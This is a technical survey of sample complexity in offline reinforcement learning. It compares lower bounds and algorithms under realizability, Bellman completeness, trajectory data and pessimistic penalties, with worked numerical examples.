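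The example has three hidden situations at each step. The evaluated policy moves from situation 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and then stays in 3. The behaviour policy almost always takes the other action, which keeps the agent in situation 1 or 2 with probability one half and otherwise sends it to 3. The learner sees only one of a huge number of observations that belong to the current situation, so no observation is likely to occur twice. The function class gives situations 1 and 2 the same value. The learner therefore can't tell them apart and has to treat them as one group.

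Grouping distorts the dynamics. Situation 1 is much more common in the data than situation 2, so when the evaluated policy's action occurs in the group, the next state is usually in the group too (at least 86% of the time for $H=20$). Chaining such steps together implies that the evaluated policy is still in the group at step 20 with probability at least 2.7%, when in fact it has left by step 3. The true value function also satisfies the grouped Bellman equations, because situations 1 and 2 have equal values, so the value at the start depends on the group's value at the end. But the behaviour policy is in the group at step 20 only about once in a million episodes.

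Jia and colleagues call the resulting ratio the aggregated concentrability coefficient, $\bar C$. They prove that when only the evaluated policy's value function is realizable, the worst-case sample complexity of policy evaluation depends on this coefficient rather than the ordinary one. Learners need at least order $\bar C/\varepsilon$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, and order $\bar C H^6\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/\varepsilon^4$ samples suffice.

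The argument so far works when the data are separate transitions. It fails for trajectories, because two consecutive actions of the evaluated policy lead from situation 1 to situation 3, which reveals the difference between situations 1 and 2. The final construction therefore repeats each step many times. In the repeats, the evaluated policy's action leaves the state unchanged, while the other action draws a fresh state from the data distribution. The behaviour policy chooses each action with probability 1/2 at each repeat, so after ten repeats the chance that it has never drawn a fresh state is below one in a thousand. Each logged trajectory then looks like a string of unrelated transitions. The evaluated policy never draws a fresh state, so its value stays the same, and its concentrability coefficient at most doubles.

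The theorem concerns estimating values between $-1$ and 1 to within about $1/(240H)$. It leaves open whether the result extends to finding a good policy. It is consistent with the positive result for complete trajectories in the next section, which assumes all-policy realizability, whereas here only one policy's value function is in the class.

| Lower bound | Value functions in the class | Coverage | Samples needed, in order | What is missing besides completeness |
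|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | every policy's | smallest eigenvalue $1/d$ | $(d/2)^H$ | concentrability |
| Zanette | every policy's | best distribution fixed in advance | $(1/(1-\gamma))^d$ | concentrability |
| Foster and colleagues | every policy's | $C_{\mathrm{all}}\le16$ | $S^{1/3}$ | complete trajectories |
| Jia and colleagues | the evaluated policy's | $C_\pi$ of order $H^3$ | $2^{\Omega(H)}$ trajectories | realizability for other policies |

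### Coverage strong enough to replace completeness

Sometimes the amplification is small enough to tolerate. At each step $h$, Wang and colleagues compare the features reached by following $\pi$ from the previous step's data with the features in step $h$'s own data. If $C_h$ bounds the ratio in every direction, realizability of $Q^\pi$ is enough for an error bound that contains the product $C_1C_2\cdots C_H$. This product stays below 2.72 when every $C_h=1+1/H$, but exceeds a million when every $C_h=2$ and $H=20$.

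The tournament method in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* avoids the product and finds a near-optimal policy assuming only that $Q^*$ is in the class. It compares candidate functions $f$ and $f'$ two at a time. For each comparison, it rounds both functions and groups state-action pairs that share the same rounded value of $f$ and the same rounded value of $f'$. It then fits the backup of $f$ with one constant per group and records the distance from $f$ to the fit. The method selects the $f$ whose largest distance over all $f'$ is smallest.

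Fitting constants means averaging within groups, and averaging cannot amplify an error. If one of the two functions is $Q^*$, the groups can represent it up to rounding, and $Q^*$ is the only function that agrees with its own fitted backup. Every wrong candidate therefore differs from its fitted backup when it is compared with $Q^*$, while $Q^*$ stays close to its own in every comparison. In the discounted two-state example, comparing weight 1 with weight 0 puts the two states into separate groups. The fitted backup then equals the exact backup, which is $\tfrac53$ at both states, while the candidate's values are 1 and 2.

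But grouping distorts the dynamics here as well, and the errors spread according to the distorted version. The method therefore needs data wherever a single transition could lead, including transitions from pairs that no policy reaches:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)\le C_{\mathcal S}\,\mu(s')\ \text{ for all }s,a,s',\qquad \mu(a\mid s)\ge 1/C_{\mathcal A}.$$

The initial-state distribution must satisfy the same bound as the transitions. Averaging transitions within groups preserves these inequalities. The inequalities fail in the process with the hidden subset because unreachable states lead to $Z$ and the data contain no sample from $Z$. One such sample would have revealed the reward there, and therefore which decision is better.

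The condition is very demanding. If transitions are deterministic, every state that anything leads to must have probability at least $1/C_{\mathcal S}$ in the data, so there can be at most $C_{\mathcal S}$ such states. The price in samples is also high. With $C=C_{\mathcal S}C_{\mathcal A}$ and $\varepsilon$ as a fraction of $V_{\max}$, the bound is of order

$$\frac{C^2\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8}.$$

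For $C=10$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is ten million times as large as the expression in Chen and Jiang's theorem with the same values. Computation also limits the method, because it enumerates all pairs of functions. It is practical for choosing among a few value functions from other algorithms, where it only requires one of them to be close to $Q^*$.

### Completeness that fails gently

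Instead of asking for more coverage, Zanette (2022), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, measures how badly completeness fails near the right answer. The inherent Bellman error takes the worst case over the whole class, including functions that no sensible algorithm would return. Zanette restricts it to functions whose own Bellman error is at most $r$:

$$\mathcal I(r)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F:\ \|f-\mathcal T^\pi f\|_\mu\le r}\ \inf_{g\in\mathcal F}\|g-\mathcal T^\pi f\|_\mu .$$

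Distances here are root mean squares over the data. When $Q^\pi$ is in the class, $\mathcal I(0)=0$, and the guarantee for policy evaluation depends on the size of the class, the concentrability coefficient, and how slowly $\mathcal I(r)$ shrinks with $r$. A failure of completeness thus raises the number of samples needed, but the error still goes to zero as the data grows.

A short calculation shows where such a factor comes from. Suppose $\mathcal I(r)\le\beta r$ for some $\beta<1$. The self-consistent variant minimizes the squared Bellman error minus the part of the backup that the class cannot fit, and so

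$$\|f-\mathcal T^\pi f\|_\mu^2-\inf_{g\in\mathcal F}\|g-\mathcal T^\pi f\|_\mu^2\ \ge\ (1-\beta^2)\,\|f-\mathcal T^\pi f\|_\mu^2 .$$

A small loss now implies a small Bellman error, up to the factor $1/(1-\beta^2)$. In the discounted two-state example this factor is 1.25 at $\gamma=0.5$ and about 21 at $\gamma=0.9$. At $\gamma=\tfrac56$ we get $\beta=1$, so the factor is infinite and every weight looks correct, as before. According to Jia and colleagues, $\beta<1$ together with realizability and concentrability gives polynomial sample complexity. But $\beta$ is hard to know in practice because it depends on the unknown transitions.

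### Reweighting the data

Two recent methods for policy evaluation change the weights on the data. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) keeps the regressions of fitted Q-evaluation but weights each sample by how often the evaluated policy would visit it, relative to how often it appears in the data. Visits $t$ steps ahead get weight $\beta^t$, where $\beta$ is now a second discount factor, unrelated to completeness.

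Let $d_\beta$ be the resulting distribution. Taking one more step with $\pi$ from $d_\beta$ gives a distribution at most $1/\beta$ times $d_\beta$ everywhere, so averaging an error over next states multiplies its root mean square under $d_\beta$ by at most $1/\sqrt\beta$. The discount multiplies it by $\gamma$, and the projection onto a convex class cannot increase it. Each round therefore multiplies the error by at most $\gamma/\sqrt\beta$, which is below 1 whenever $\beta>\gamma^2$. In the two-state example with $\gamma=0.9$, equal weights make the error grow by 8% per round. Weighting with $\beta=\gamma$ puts 95% of the weight on the state with feature 2, and the error then shrinks by 9% per round.

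However, the learner has to estimate the weights, which requires another function class that contains the true ratio. In the hidden-subset problem, the ratio is zero at exactly the unreachable states, so this class would need one function per subset, and its size would make the sample bound depend on $S$ again.

Li and Jiang (2026), in *Q-MMR*, need no class of ratios. They assume trajectory data and $Q^\pi\in\mathcal F$, and assign a separate weight to every data point, working forwards from the first step. At step $h$ they choose the new weights $w_h$ so that, for every $f$ in the class,

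$$\frac1n\sum_i w_h^{(i)}f\big(s_h^{(i)},a_h^{(i)}\big)\ \approx\ \frac1n\sum_i w_{h-1}^{(i)}f\big(s_h^{(i)},\pi\big),$$

where $f(s,\pi)$ averages $f$ over the actions $\pi$ takes in $s$. The estimate of the policy's value is the weighted sum of the logged rewards, averaged over trajectories. Since $Q^\pi$ is one of the functions $f$, its terms cancel from one step to the next. What remains is the mismatch in these equations, which the learner can compute, plus noise proportional to the root mean square of the weights divided by $\sqrt n$. The bound doesn't contain $\log|\mathcal F|$ at all. When the data come from $\pi$ itself, weights of 1 are enough for sampling noise to be the only error, as in simple averaging of returns.

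An exponential lower bound for trajectory data with only $Q^\pi$ realizable is consistent with the guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the weights that the dataset forces on the learner. In the problems of Jia and colleagues, a polynomial number of trajectories must leave either large weights or a large mismatch. In the process with the special states, the same matching requires the total weight to grow by a factor of $\sqrt k$ at every step to imitate the special state's feature with ordinary pairs. For $d=8$ and $H=20$, the total weight reaches about a million at the last step, where it multiplies the noise of the $\pm1$ rewards.

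## How do complete trajectories make all-policy realizability enough?

In the hidden-subset process of the previous section, a learner with separate transitions needs a sample size that grows with the number of states. Complete trajectories make learning in this process easy. Suppose the behaviour policy takes the gamble in half of its episodes. Each of those episodes passes through a reachable intermediate state, so the learner doesn't have to work out which intermediate states are reachable. The return shows whether the episode ended in $X$, and a few dozen returns are enough to tell whether the chance of that is $\tfrac14$ or $\tfrac12$.

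Averaging returns works here only because the agent's actions after the gamble don't matter. In most processes they do, and the average return then measures the value of the behaviour policy, which may choose badly. *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and Szepesvári, 2023) shows how to avoid this problem for linear classes. If every policy's value is linear in the features, then the states where the choice of action matters behave like states in a linear MDP. Only states where the choice hardly matters can break the linearity, and there a learner can accept whatever action the behaviour policy took.

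Weisz and his co-authors used this in an online algorithm, which collects its own data. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári, 2024) applied it to logged trajectories and obtained the first polynomial bound under linear all-policy realizability and ordinary all-policy coverage.

### States where the choice hardly matters

The range of a state $s$ at step $h$ is the largest difference that the choice of action there can make, under any later behaviour:

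$$\operatorname{range}(s)=\sup_\pi\,\max_{a,a'}\big(Q_h^\pi(s,a)-Q_h^\pi(s,a')\big).$$

Tkachuk and colleagues illustrate the problem with a state whose two actions both have feature 1 and value 1. One action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state with value 0. The other gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state with value 0.5. The weight 1 represents the action values exactly, but no linear function can represent the rewards, because the two actions have the same feature and different rewards. The range of this state is zero, so treating both actions as if they were the first one loses no value. This is called skipping the state, and it turns the example into a linear MDP.

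Skipping also removes the problem in the earlier examples where all-policy realizability held without Bellman completeness. In the example with features 1 and 2 and no rewards, each second-step state has one action, so its range is zero. States also have one action and zero range in the process where regression errors grew by a fifth per step. A learner that skips all these states uses the logged return as its regression target, which is exactly zero, so there is no error to amplify.

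Skipping states of small but nonzero range can lower a policy's value. If the policy follows the behaviour policy wherever the range is at most $\alpha$, it loses at most $\alpha$ at each step, and so at most $H\alpha$ over an episode.

### Why transitions to the other states are linear

The argument resembles the earlier proof that closure forces a linear MDP, except that the two policies now differ at many states instead of one. Assume the features have length at most 1, and let $B$ be an upper bound on the length of the coefficient vectors $w_h^\pi$ over all policies and steps.

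Suppose first that under some later behaviour $\pi$, the best and worst actions at every next state $x$ differ in value by $g(x)\ge\alpha$. Take any function $f$ of the next state with values between 0 and $H$. Policy $\pi_1$ plays the best action at $x$ with probability $\alpha f(x)/(Hg(x))$, which is at most 1, and otherwise plays the worst. Policy $\pi_2$ always plays the worst. Both then continue with $\pi$. Their values one step earlier differ by

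$$Q_h^{\pi_1}(s,a)-Q_h^{\pi_2}(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\frac{\alpha f(s')}{H g(s')}\,g(s')\Big]=\frac{\alpha}{H}\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}[f(s')].$$

Both values on the left are linear in $\phi_h(s,a)$ by assumption, so the expectation of $f$ is linear too, with a coefficient vector of length at most $2BH/\alpha$. The rewards are then also linear, since a reward is an action value minus the expected value of the next state.

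Since $f$ was arbitrary, the backup of even a badly wrong value estimate lies in the class of linear functions, provided the class allows coefficient vectors of norm up to order $BH/\alpha$. Bellman completeness requires this only for $f$ in the class.

If $g(x)=0$ for every $\pi$, the division is impossible, and no pair of policies can be used to determine how often a state-action pair leads to $x$. These are exactly the states to skip. The policies that produce a gap may differ from state to state, so Weisz and colleagues fix about $4d\log\log d$ policies per step, chosen so that the range of a state is never more than $\sqrt{2d}$ times the largest gap these policies produce there.

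This argument needs all-policy realizability because it involves odd policies that nobody would want to run. Jia and colleagues proved that evaluation can require exponentially many trajectories when only the evaluated policy's value function lies in the class.

### A return that continues through skipped states

Let $\omega(s)$ be the probability of skipping $s$. It is 1 for states of very low range, 0 above a threshold, and falls linearly in between. (The gradual fall is a technical convenience. With a sharp cutoff, a tiny change in an estimated range could change the regression targets abruptly.)

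To build the target for a pair $(s_h,a_h)$, the learner follows the logged trajectory forward, adding up rewards until it reaches a state that it does not skip. There it stops and adds its current value estimate. Averaged over the random stopping step $\tau$, the target is

$$\sum_{\tau>h} p_\tau\Big(r_h+\dots+r_{\tau-1}+\max_{a'}\hat f_\tau(s_\tau,a')\Big),\qquad p_\tau=(1-\omega(s_\tau))\prod_{u=h+1}^{\tau-1}\omega(s_u).$$

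Suppose the next three states have skipping probabilities 1, 0.7 and 0. The learner then stops at the second with probability 0.3 and at the third with probability 0.7. If the rewards from step $h$ on are 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and the value estimates at the second and third states are 6 and 4, the target is $0.3\times6.7+0.7\times5.7=6$. The formula reduces to the ordinary target of fitted Q-iteration when every skipping probability is 0, and to the logged return when every one is 1.

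The mean of this target is linear. It equals the mean of the full logged return plus one correction for each later state at which the learner might stop. The mean of the full logged return is the behaviour policy's value, which is linear by assumption. Each correction is zero at skipped states, so the argument with $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ applies to it.

A separate transition is not enough to compute the target when its next state $s'$ is a state to skip. The learner then also needs the rewards after $s'$ and the first unskipped state that follows, but in a large state space no other sample starts from $s'$. Substituting a fitted value at $s'$ would bring back the one-step backup, which need not be linear.

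Tkachuk and colleagues say only that transitions drawn separately at every step from the behaviour policy's own occupancy are "likely not sufficient", because the stopping probability is a product over several states of the same episode. The known lower bounds don't settle whether they are sufficient. The closest one, the second bound of Foster and colleagues, relies on hiding the later steps of the episode, as Jia and colleagues point out.

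### Searching over what to skip

The learner does not know the ranges, and estimating them looks at least as hard as the original problem. The 2024 algorithm avoids estimating them by considering every candidate skipping rule. Each candidate consists of about $4d\log\log d+16$ coefficient vectors per step, used in place of the policies that reveal the gaps. For each candidate, the algorithm works backwards from step $H$ and, at each step, keeps the set of all coefficient vectors that are plausible given the later steps. It rejects the candidate if the value estimates from the vectors in any set differ too much, on average, over the logged state-action pairs. It then picks the remaining candidate with the highest estimated return from $s_1$ and acts greedily on the corresponding value estimates.

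All-policy coverage makes it safe to pick the highest estimate, despite the earlier examples of overestimation. Each surviving estimate is close to the value of a real policy that follows the behaviour policy in the skipped states and acts greedily elsewhere. No real policy is better than the optimal one, so no surviving estimate can be much higher than the optimal value. The correct rule also survives, and its policy is within about $H\alpha$ of optimal.

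For the surviving candidates, Tkachuk and colleagues bound the average error at each step by order $C_{\mathrm{all}}^2H^{5/2}d^2/\sqrt n$, where $n$ counts trajectories. The loss in return is about $H$ times that, so the required number of trajectories is of order

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{all}}^4H^7d^4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithms. The threshold $\alpha$ does not appear because the coefficient length $BH/\alpha$ enters only through a logarithm, so the algorithm can afford to set $\alpha$ to order $\varepsilon/H$.

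In October 2025, Tkachuk and colleagues tightened one lemma in the analysis of the same algorithm. This lowered the bound on the error per step to order $C_{\mathrm{all}}^{3/2}H^{5/2}d^{3/2}/\sqrt n$, and the sufficient sample size to order $C_{\mathrm{all}}^3H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$. The new sample size is smaller by a factor of $C_{\mathrm{all}}d$, which is 100 when $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ and $d$ are both 10.

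The main result of the 2025 paper concerns policy evaluation, where picking the highest estimate makes no sense. The policy to evaluate, $\pi_e$, may have any value. Their method again produces one estimate per candidate rule. Each is accurate for a modified version of $\pi_e$ that follows the behaviour policy in skipped states, and the question is which modified version has nearly the same value as $\pi_e$ itself. The difference between the two values equals a sum over steps of

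$$\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_e}\Big[Q^{\mathrm{mod}}(s,\pi_e)-Q^{\mathrm{mod}}(s,\pi_{\mathrm{mod}})\Big],$$

where $Q^{\mathrm{mod}}$ is the modified policy's value function and $Q(s,\pi)$ averages over the actions of $\pi$. This expression does not contain the unknown value of $\pi_e$. The learner can estimate the size of the difference on the logged states and choose the candidate that makes it smallest.

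This requires the modified policy's action probabilities, and therefore the behaviour policy's. The bound is of order $C_{\mathrm{all}}^5H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. The two extra powers of $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ come from converting an average over logged states into one over the states that $\pi_e$ visits, which multiplies the error by $C_{\mathrm{all}}$. The 2024 paper predicted that evaluating policies would be no harder than optimizing them, but so far the evaluation bound is larger than the optimization bound and requires more information.

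Both papers left open whether this can be done in reasonable time. With $d=10$ and $H=20$, one candidate rule has roughly 10,000 numbers, so a grid search is infeasible. The set of surviving candidates is also not convex, because the stopping probabilities are products of skipping probabilities. The online algorithm of Weisz and colleagues, which needs on the order of $H^{11}d^7/\varepsilon^2$ interactions, has the same difficulty.

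### One regression per step

*Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (Zheng, November 2026) solved the computational problem for policy optimization. Its algorithm makes a single backward pass with one convex regression per step. It uses these regressions to decide what to skip, so it doesn't have to search over skipping rules.

Suppose the regression at some step gives estimates $\hat q(s,a)$, and an error bar $W(s)$ guarantees that every estimate at $s$ is within $W(s)$ of the truth. If the largest and smallest estimates at $s$ differ by less than $2W(s)$, the algorithm skips $s$ when it builds targets for earlier steps. Otherwise it stops there and uses the value

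$$v(s)=\max_a\hat q(s,a)-W(s).$$

The value $v(s)$ always lies between the true values of the worst and best actions at $s$. It is at most the true value of the action with the highest estimate. Since the highest and lowest estimates differ by at least $2W(s)$, $v(s)$ is also at least the lowest estimate plus $W(s)$, which is at least the true value of the action with the lowest estimate. So some random mixture of the best and worst actions is worth exactly $v(s)$.

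For example, suppose the estimated values of two actions are 5 and 3 with an error bar of 0.5, and the true values are 4.8 and 3.3. The algorithm uses $v(s)=4.5$, and a policy that plays the better action with probability 0.8 has value exactly 4.5. With an error bar of 1.2, the algorithm would skip the state.

The proof uses a policy that the learner never computes, which Zheng calls the witness. It plays the right mixture wherever the algorithm stops and follows the behaviour policy wherever it skips. The mean of the stopped return at an earlier step is exactly the witness's action value there. All-policy realizability makes that value linear, so the next regression has a target inside the class and no bias. The regression's error bar then makes it possible to extend the witness one step further back.

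In fitted Q-iteration, an error at a later step can make the next regression target fall outside the function class. With complete trajectories, the later error only changes which policy's value the targets estimate, and the class contains every policy's value function.

The error bars come from $n$ reference trajectories. At each step the algorithm forms the matrix $V_h=\lambda_0I+\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top$ from the logged features and sets the error bar $W(s)$ proportional to the largest $\sqrt{\phi_h(s,a)^\top V_h^{-1}\phi_h(s,a)}$ over actions. $W(s)$ is large when some action's feature vector points in a direction that is rare in the logged data. Each regression then uses a fresh block of trajectories, so the rule for building its targets is fixed before that data is used. The regression also keeps its predictions at the reference pairs close to the range of possible returns, so the final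 bound depends on $B$ only logarithmically.

The algorithm returns the policy that is greedy for $\hat q$. The witness is within $2W(s)$ of the best action in states where the algorithm stops, and within $4W(s)$ in skipped states, because the true action values there differ by at most $4W(s)$. The greedy action is within $2W(s)$ of the best in every state. Adding the two losses over the episode gives at most $6H$ times the average error bar, where bars above $H$ count as $H$ because no loss can exceed $H$.

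### Zheng's sample size in powers of the parameters

Zheng gives an explicit budget and shows that it is polynomial, but does not reduce it to powers of $C_{\mathrm{all}}$, $H$ and $d$. To do so, let $A$, $J$ and $F$ be the three logarithmic terms in the budget, each of order $d$ up to logarithms.

The average squared error bar on the paths of any policy is at most $128\,C_{\mathrm{all}}H^2AJ/n$. Zheng asks for its square root to be at most $\varepsilon/(8H)$, which gives

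$$n\approx\frac{8192\,C_{\mathrm{all}}H^4AJ}{\varepsilon^2}\sim\frac{C_{\mathrm{all}}H^4d^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Each regression block has $m=64H^2F/q$ trajectories, where $q=A/n$ is the permitted mean squared error. Since $F/A$ is of constant order up to logarithms, $m$ is of order $H^2n$. There are $H$ such blocks, so the total is

$$N=n+Hm\sim H^3n\sim\frac{C_{\mathrm{all}}H^7d^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

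For $C_{\mathrm{all}}=d=10$ and $H=20$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the 2024 bound is about $1.3\times10^{17}/\varepsilon^2$, the 2025 bound is about $1.3\times10^{15}/\varepsilon^2$ and Zheng's is about $1.3\times10^{12}/\varepsilon^2$. These figures only show how the bounds scale. The explicit constants in Zheng's bound multiply to more than half a million, excluding logarithmic factors, and the other two papers don't state theirs.

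The power of $H$ could probably be reduced without a new idea. In the proof, the regression error adds $2nq$ to a sum that already contains $32H^2A$, and Zheng chooses $q$ so that this term is only $2A$. Choosing $q=H^2A/n$ would make the term $2H^2A$. The sum would still satisfy the bound of $34H^2A$ that the proof uses next, and the total number of trajectories would fall to order $C_{\mathrm{all}}H^5d^2/\varepsilon^2$. Zheng does not make this change, but says that the powers of horizon, dimension and coverage are open to improvement. The power of $\varepsilon$ cannot be improved, because even a one-step problem with two actions requires order $1/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories.

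### When the data cover features instead of states

A second version of the algorithm replaces $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ with a weaker coefficient $C$, a bound on the relative condition number $\kappa_\pi$ of every policy. It needs order

$$\frac{C\,H^3d\,(B^2+H^2d)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

trajectories. In the tabular case the features are indicators and no value exceeds $H$, so $B$ is at most $H\sqrt d$ and the bound becomes $CH^5d^2/\varepsilon^2$. But $B$ depends on how the features are scaled. Dividing every feature by 100 leaves the class and the coverage unchanged, yet it multiplies $B^2$ by 10,000. In the main theorem the same change only adds to a logarithm.

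Wang and colleagues' construction showed that this kind of coverage is far too weak when the data are separate transitions. A complete trajectory in their process consists entirely of the special states missing from the separate transitions, so the average return gives the answer almost immediately.

The second version also holds for value functions that are only approximately linear. If every policy's value is within $\eta$ of a linear function, the additional loss is at most $54H\sqrt{Cd}\,\eta$. For $C=d=10$, $H=20$ and $\eta=10^{-4}$, this loss is at most about 1.1 out of a possible return of 20. The 2024 theorem assumes that $\eta$ is below order $\varepsilon^2/(C_{\mathrm{all}}^2H^5d^2)$, which for the same numbers and $\varepsilon=1$ is about $3\times10^{-11}$.

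| Result | Task | Trajectories, up to logarithms | Behaviour policy | Known to run in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tkachuk and colleagues, 2024 | optimization | $C_{\mathrm{all}}^4H^7d^4/\varepsilon^2$ | unknown | no |
| Tkachuk and colleagues, 2025 | optimization | $C_{\mathrm{all}}^3H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$ | unknown | no |
| Tkachuk and colleagues, 2025 | evaluation | $C_{\mathrm{all}}^5H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$ | known | no |
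| Zheng, state-action coverage | optimization | $C_{\mathrm{all}}H^7d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | unknown | yes |
| Zheng, feature coverage | optimization | $CH^3d(B^2+H^2d)/\varepsilon^2$ | unknown | yes, if $B$ is moderate |

Zheng's method finds a good policy but does not evaluate a given one, because the witness is whatever policy the regressions produce. The computational question from the 2025 paper is still open for policy evaluation.

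All five bounds assume that one behaviour policy generated every trajectory. This is restrictive because logs often come from many people, and in some environments no single policy covers everything well. If two drivers recorded a log, what follows a given state depends on who was driving. The average logged return from that state therefore need not be the value of any policy that looks only at the current state, and realizability applies only to such policies.

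### Why the class has to be linear

A table in the 2025 paper shows what is possible with trajectory data and all-policy coverage when the function class contains every policy's value function. It lists the polynomial bounds above for linear classes and an impossibility result for general classes, citing Foster and colleagues for the latter.

That citation does not prove the entry. Foster and colleagues state their theorems for separate transitions and list trajectory data as an open question in their conclusion. The two functions in their class can also serve as features, so the trajectory bounds apply with $d=2$.

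The same trick turns any finite class of $N$ functions into a linear one with $d=N$. The sample size is then polynomial in $N$, whereas the bounds under Bellman completeness grow only with $\log N$. A hardness result for general classes would therefore have to use classes so large that $N$ is large even though $\log N$ is small.

Both proofs depend on linearity, but in different places. Weisz and colleagues subtract one policy's value function from another's and rescale the difference. The result stays in a linear class, apart from the limit on coefficient length, but may fall outside a general one. Zheng's witness argument works for any class that contains every policy's value function, but the skipping rule needs an error bar at each state, including states missing from the log. In a linear class, data on $d$ directions provide these error bars.

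To see what can go wrong otherwise, take a class with the zero function and a million others, each equal to 1 on its own millionth of the states and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the zero function is correct. Every function in the class is then right on all but at most a millionth of the states, so any fit has a tiny average error. But after 1,000 samples, at least 99.9% of the states lie in regions with no samples. At each of these states, some function that fits all the data equals 1, so a valid error bar must include 1. An algorithm like Zheng's would skip nearly every state, and its targets would reflect little more than the behaviour policy. This method therefore fails for such a class, though another might succeed.

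## How many samples does a linear MDP need when the data cover only one policy?

About $Cd^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories are enough, where $C$ is the relative condition number of the policy that the learner has to match. How well the data cover other policies doesn't matter. Fitted Q-iteration has no such guarantee, because it can overestimate the value of actions that are rare in the data. Pessimism fixes this by ranking actions according to a lower bound on their value.

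### Two lucky tries against a thousand

Suppose a learner must choose between two actions. The log contains 1,000 tries of a common action, with an average reward of 0.6, and two tries of a rare action, which both gave a reward of 1. The true mean of the rare action is 0.3, so two successes in a row happen 9% of the time. A learner that picks the action with the higher average reward in the log picks the rare action.

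Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, subtract a penalty from each average. For an action $a$ that occurs $N(a)$ times among $|\mathcal A|$ possible actions, it is

$$\Gamma(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal A|/\delta)}{2N(a)}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every true mean is within its penalty of the observed average. At $\delta=0.05$, the penalties are 0.047 for the common action and 1.047 for the rare one. The lower bounds are 0.553 and $-0.047$, so the learner picks the common action. Even if every try succeeded, the rare action would need 11 tries to overtake it.

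Let $r(a)$ be the true mean of an action, $\hat r(a)$ its observed average and $\hat a$ the action with the largest lower bound. If all the penalties are valid, then for every action $a$

$$r(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat a)-\Gamma(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(a)-\Gamma(a)\;\ge\;r(a)-2\Gamma(a).$$

So the loss against any action is at most twice that action's own penalty, which is 0.094 for the common action. For a greedy learner, the same reasoning bounds the loss only by $\Gamma(a)+\Gamma(\hat a)$, and the second term can be large.

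However, pessimism also makes the learner reject good actions that are rare in the data. If the true mean of the rare action were 0.9, the learner would still pick the common one and lose 0.3. The guarantee allows this loss because its bound is twice the rare action's penalty, which is more than 2.

Pessimism is not always the best rule. If the learner knows that the best action makes up at least 80% of the log, it can ignore the rewards and pick the most frequent action. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved a bound that limits the expected loss to about $2\times10^{-10}$ after 100 samples in this case. But this can fail when there are several states, because the best action can be in the minority at a few of them even if $C_\pi$ is close to 1. More data then never corrects the mistake, whereas the pessimistic rule still converges.

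### Penalties in a table of states

In a process with several steps and $S$ states, the learner works backward from the last step. At each step, it estimates the next-state distribution of each state-action pair from the log, backs up the next step's values and subtracts the penalty. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (Yin and Wang, 2021) uses a penalty of order $H/\sqrt{N_h(s,a)}$, where $N_h(s,a)$ counts the samples of the pair at step $h$. The penalty includes the factor $H$ because future returns can differ by that much.

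As in the bandit, the loss against a comparator $\pi$ is at most twice the penalties along the path of $\pi$. (The proof for linear MDPs below covers this case.) With $n$ trajectories, $N_h(s,a)$ is about $n\mu_h(s,a)$, which is at least $n\,d_h^\pi(s,a)/C_\pi$. If $\pi$ is deterministic and visits state $s$ with probability $d_h^\pi(s)$, its expected penalty at step $h$ is, up to constants and logarithms,

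$$\sum_s d_h^\pi(s)\,\frac{H}{\sqrt{n\,\mu_h(s,\pi(s))}}\;\le\;H\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi}{n}}\sum_s\sqrt{d_h^\pi(s)}\;\le\;H\sqrt{\frac{SC_\pi}{n}}.$$

Adding up the errors over $H$ steps gives a total error of order $H^2\sqrt{SC_\pi/n}$, so about $H^4SC_\pi/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories are enough. The number of actions appears only in a logarithm, because $\pi$ takes one action in each state.

Rashidinejad and colleagues study the discounted version and need about $SC_\pi/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2)$ transitions, one horizon factor more than this calculation suggests. The extra factor comes from splitting the log into about $1/(1-\gamma)$ parts and using a new part for each round of value iteration. Splitting simplifies the proof by keeping each round's data independent of the value estimate being backed up, but it wastes data.

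Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the requirement to $SC_\pi/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ transitions, or $H^3SC_\pi/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories with a finite horizon, when the comparator is optimal. Up to logarithms, no algorithm can do better. They save one horizon factor by reusing the data and another by basing the penalty on the estimated variance of the next state's value:

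$$\Gamma_h(s,a)\approx\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat V_{h+1}(s')\big)}{N_h(s,a)}}+\frac{H}{N_h(s,a)}.$$

The second term is small for pairs with many samples. The first reduces the data needed by a factor of $H$ because the next value can't vary widely at every step. The return lies between 0 and $H$, so its variance is at most $H^2/4$. For a deterministic policy with fixed rewards, this variance equals the sum over steps of the expected variance of the next state's value. These expected variances therefore add up to at most $H^2/4$ over all $H$ steps, whereas the cruder penalty allows about $H^2$ for each step. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the horizon factor in the error falls from $H^2$ to $H^{3/2}$, so for $H=20$ the learner needs 20 times less data.

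The bound of Li and colleagues holds for every target $\varepsilon$ up to $H$. An earlier algorithm's bound has the same leading term, but the algorithm reaches that rate only after about $H^9SC_\pi$ transitions, or $5\times10^{11}\,SC_\pi$ for $H=20$. The constants in the newer theorem are still large, and in the discounted case the explicit sufficient constant is about three million.

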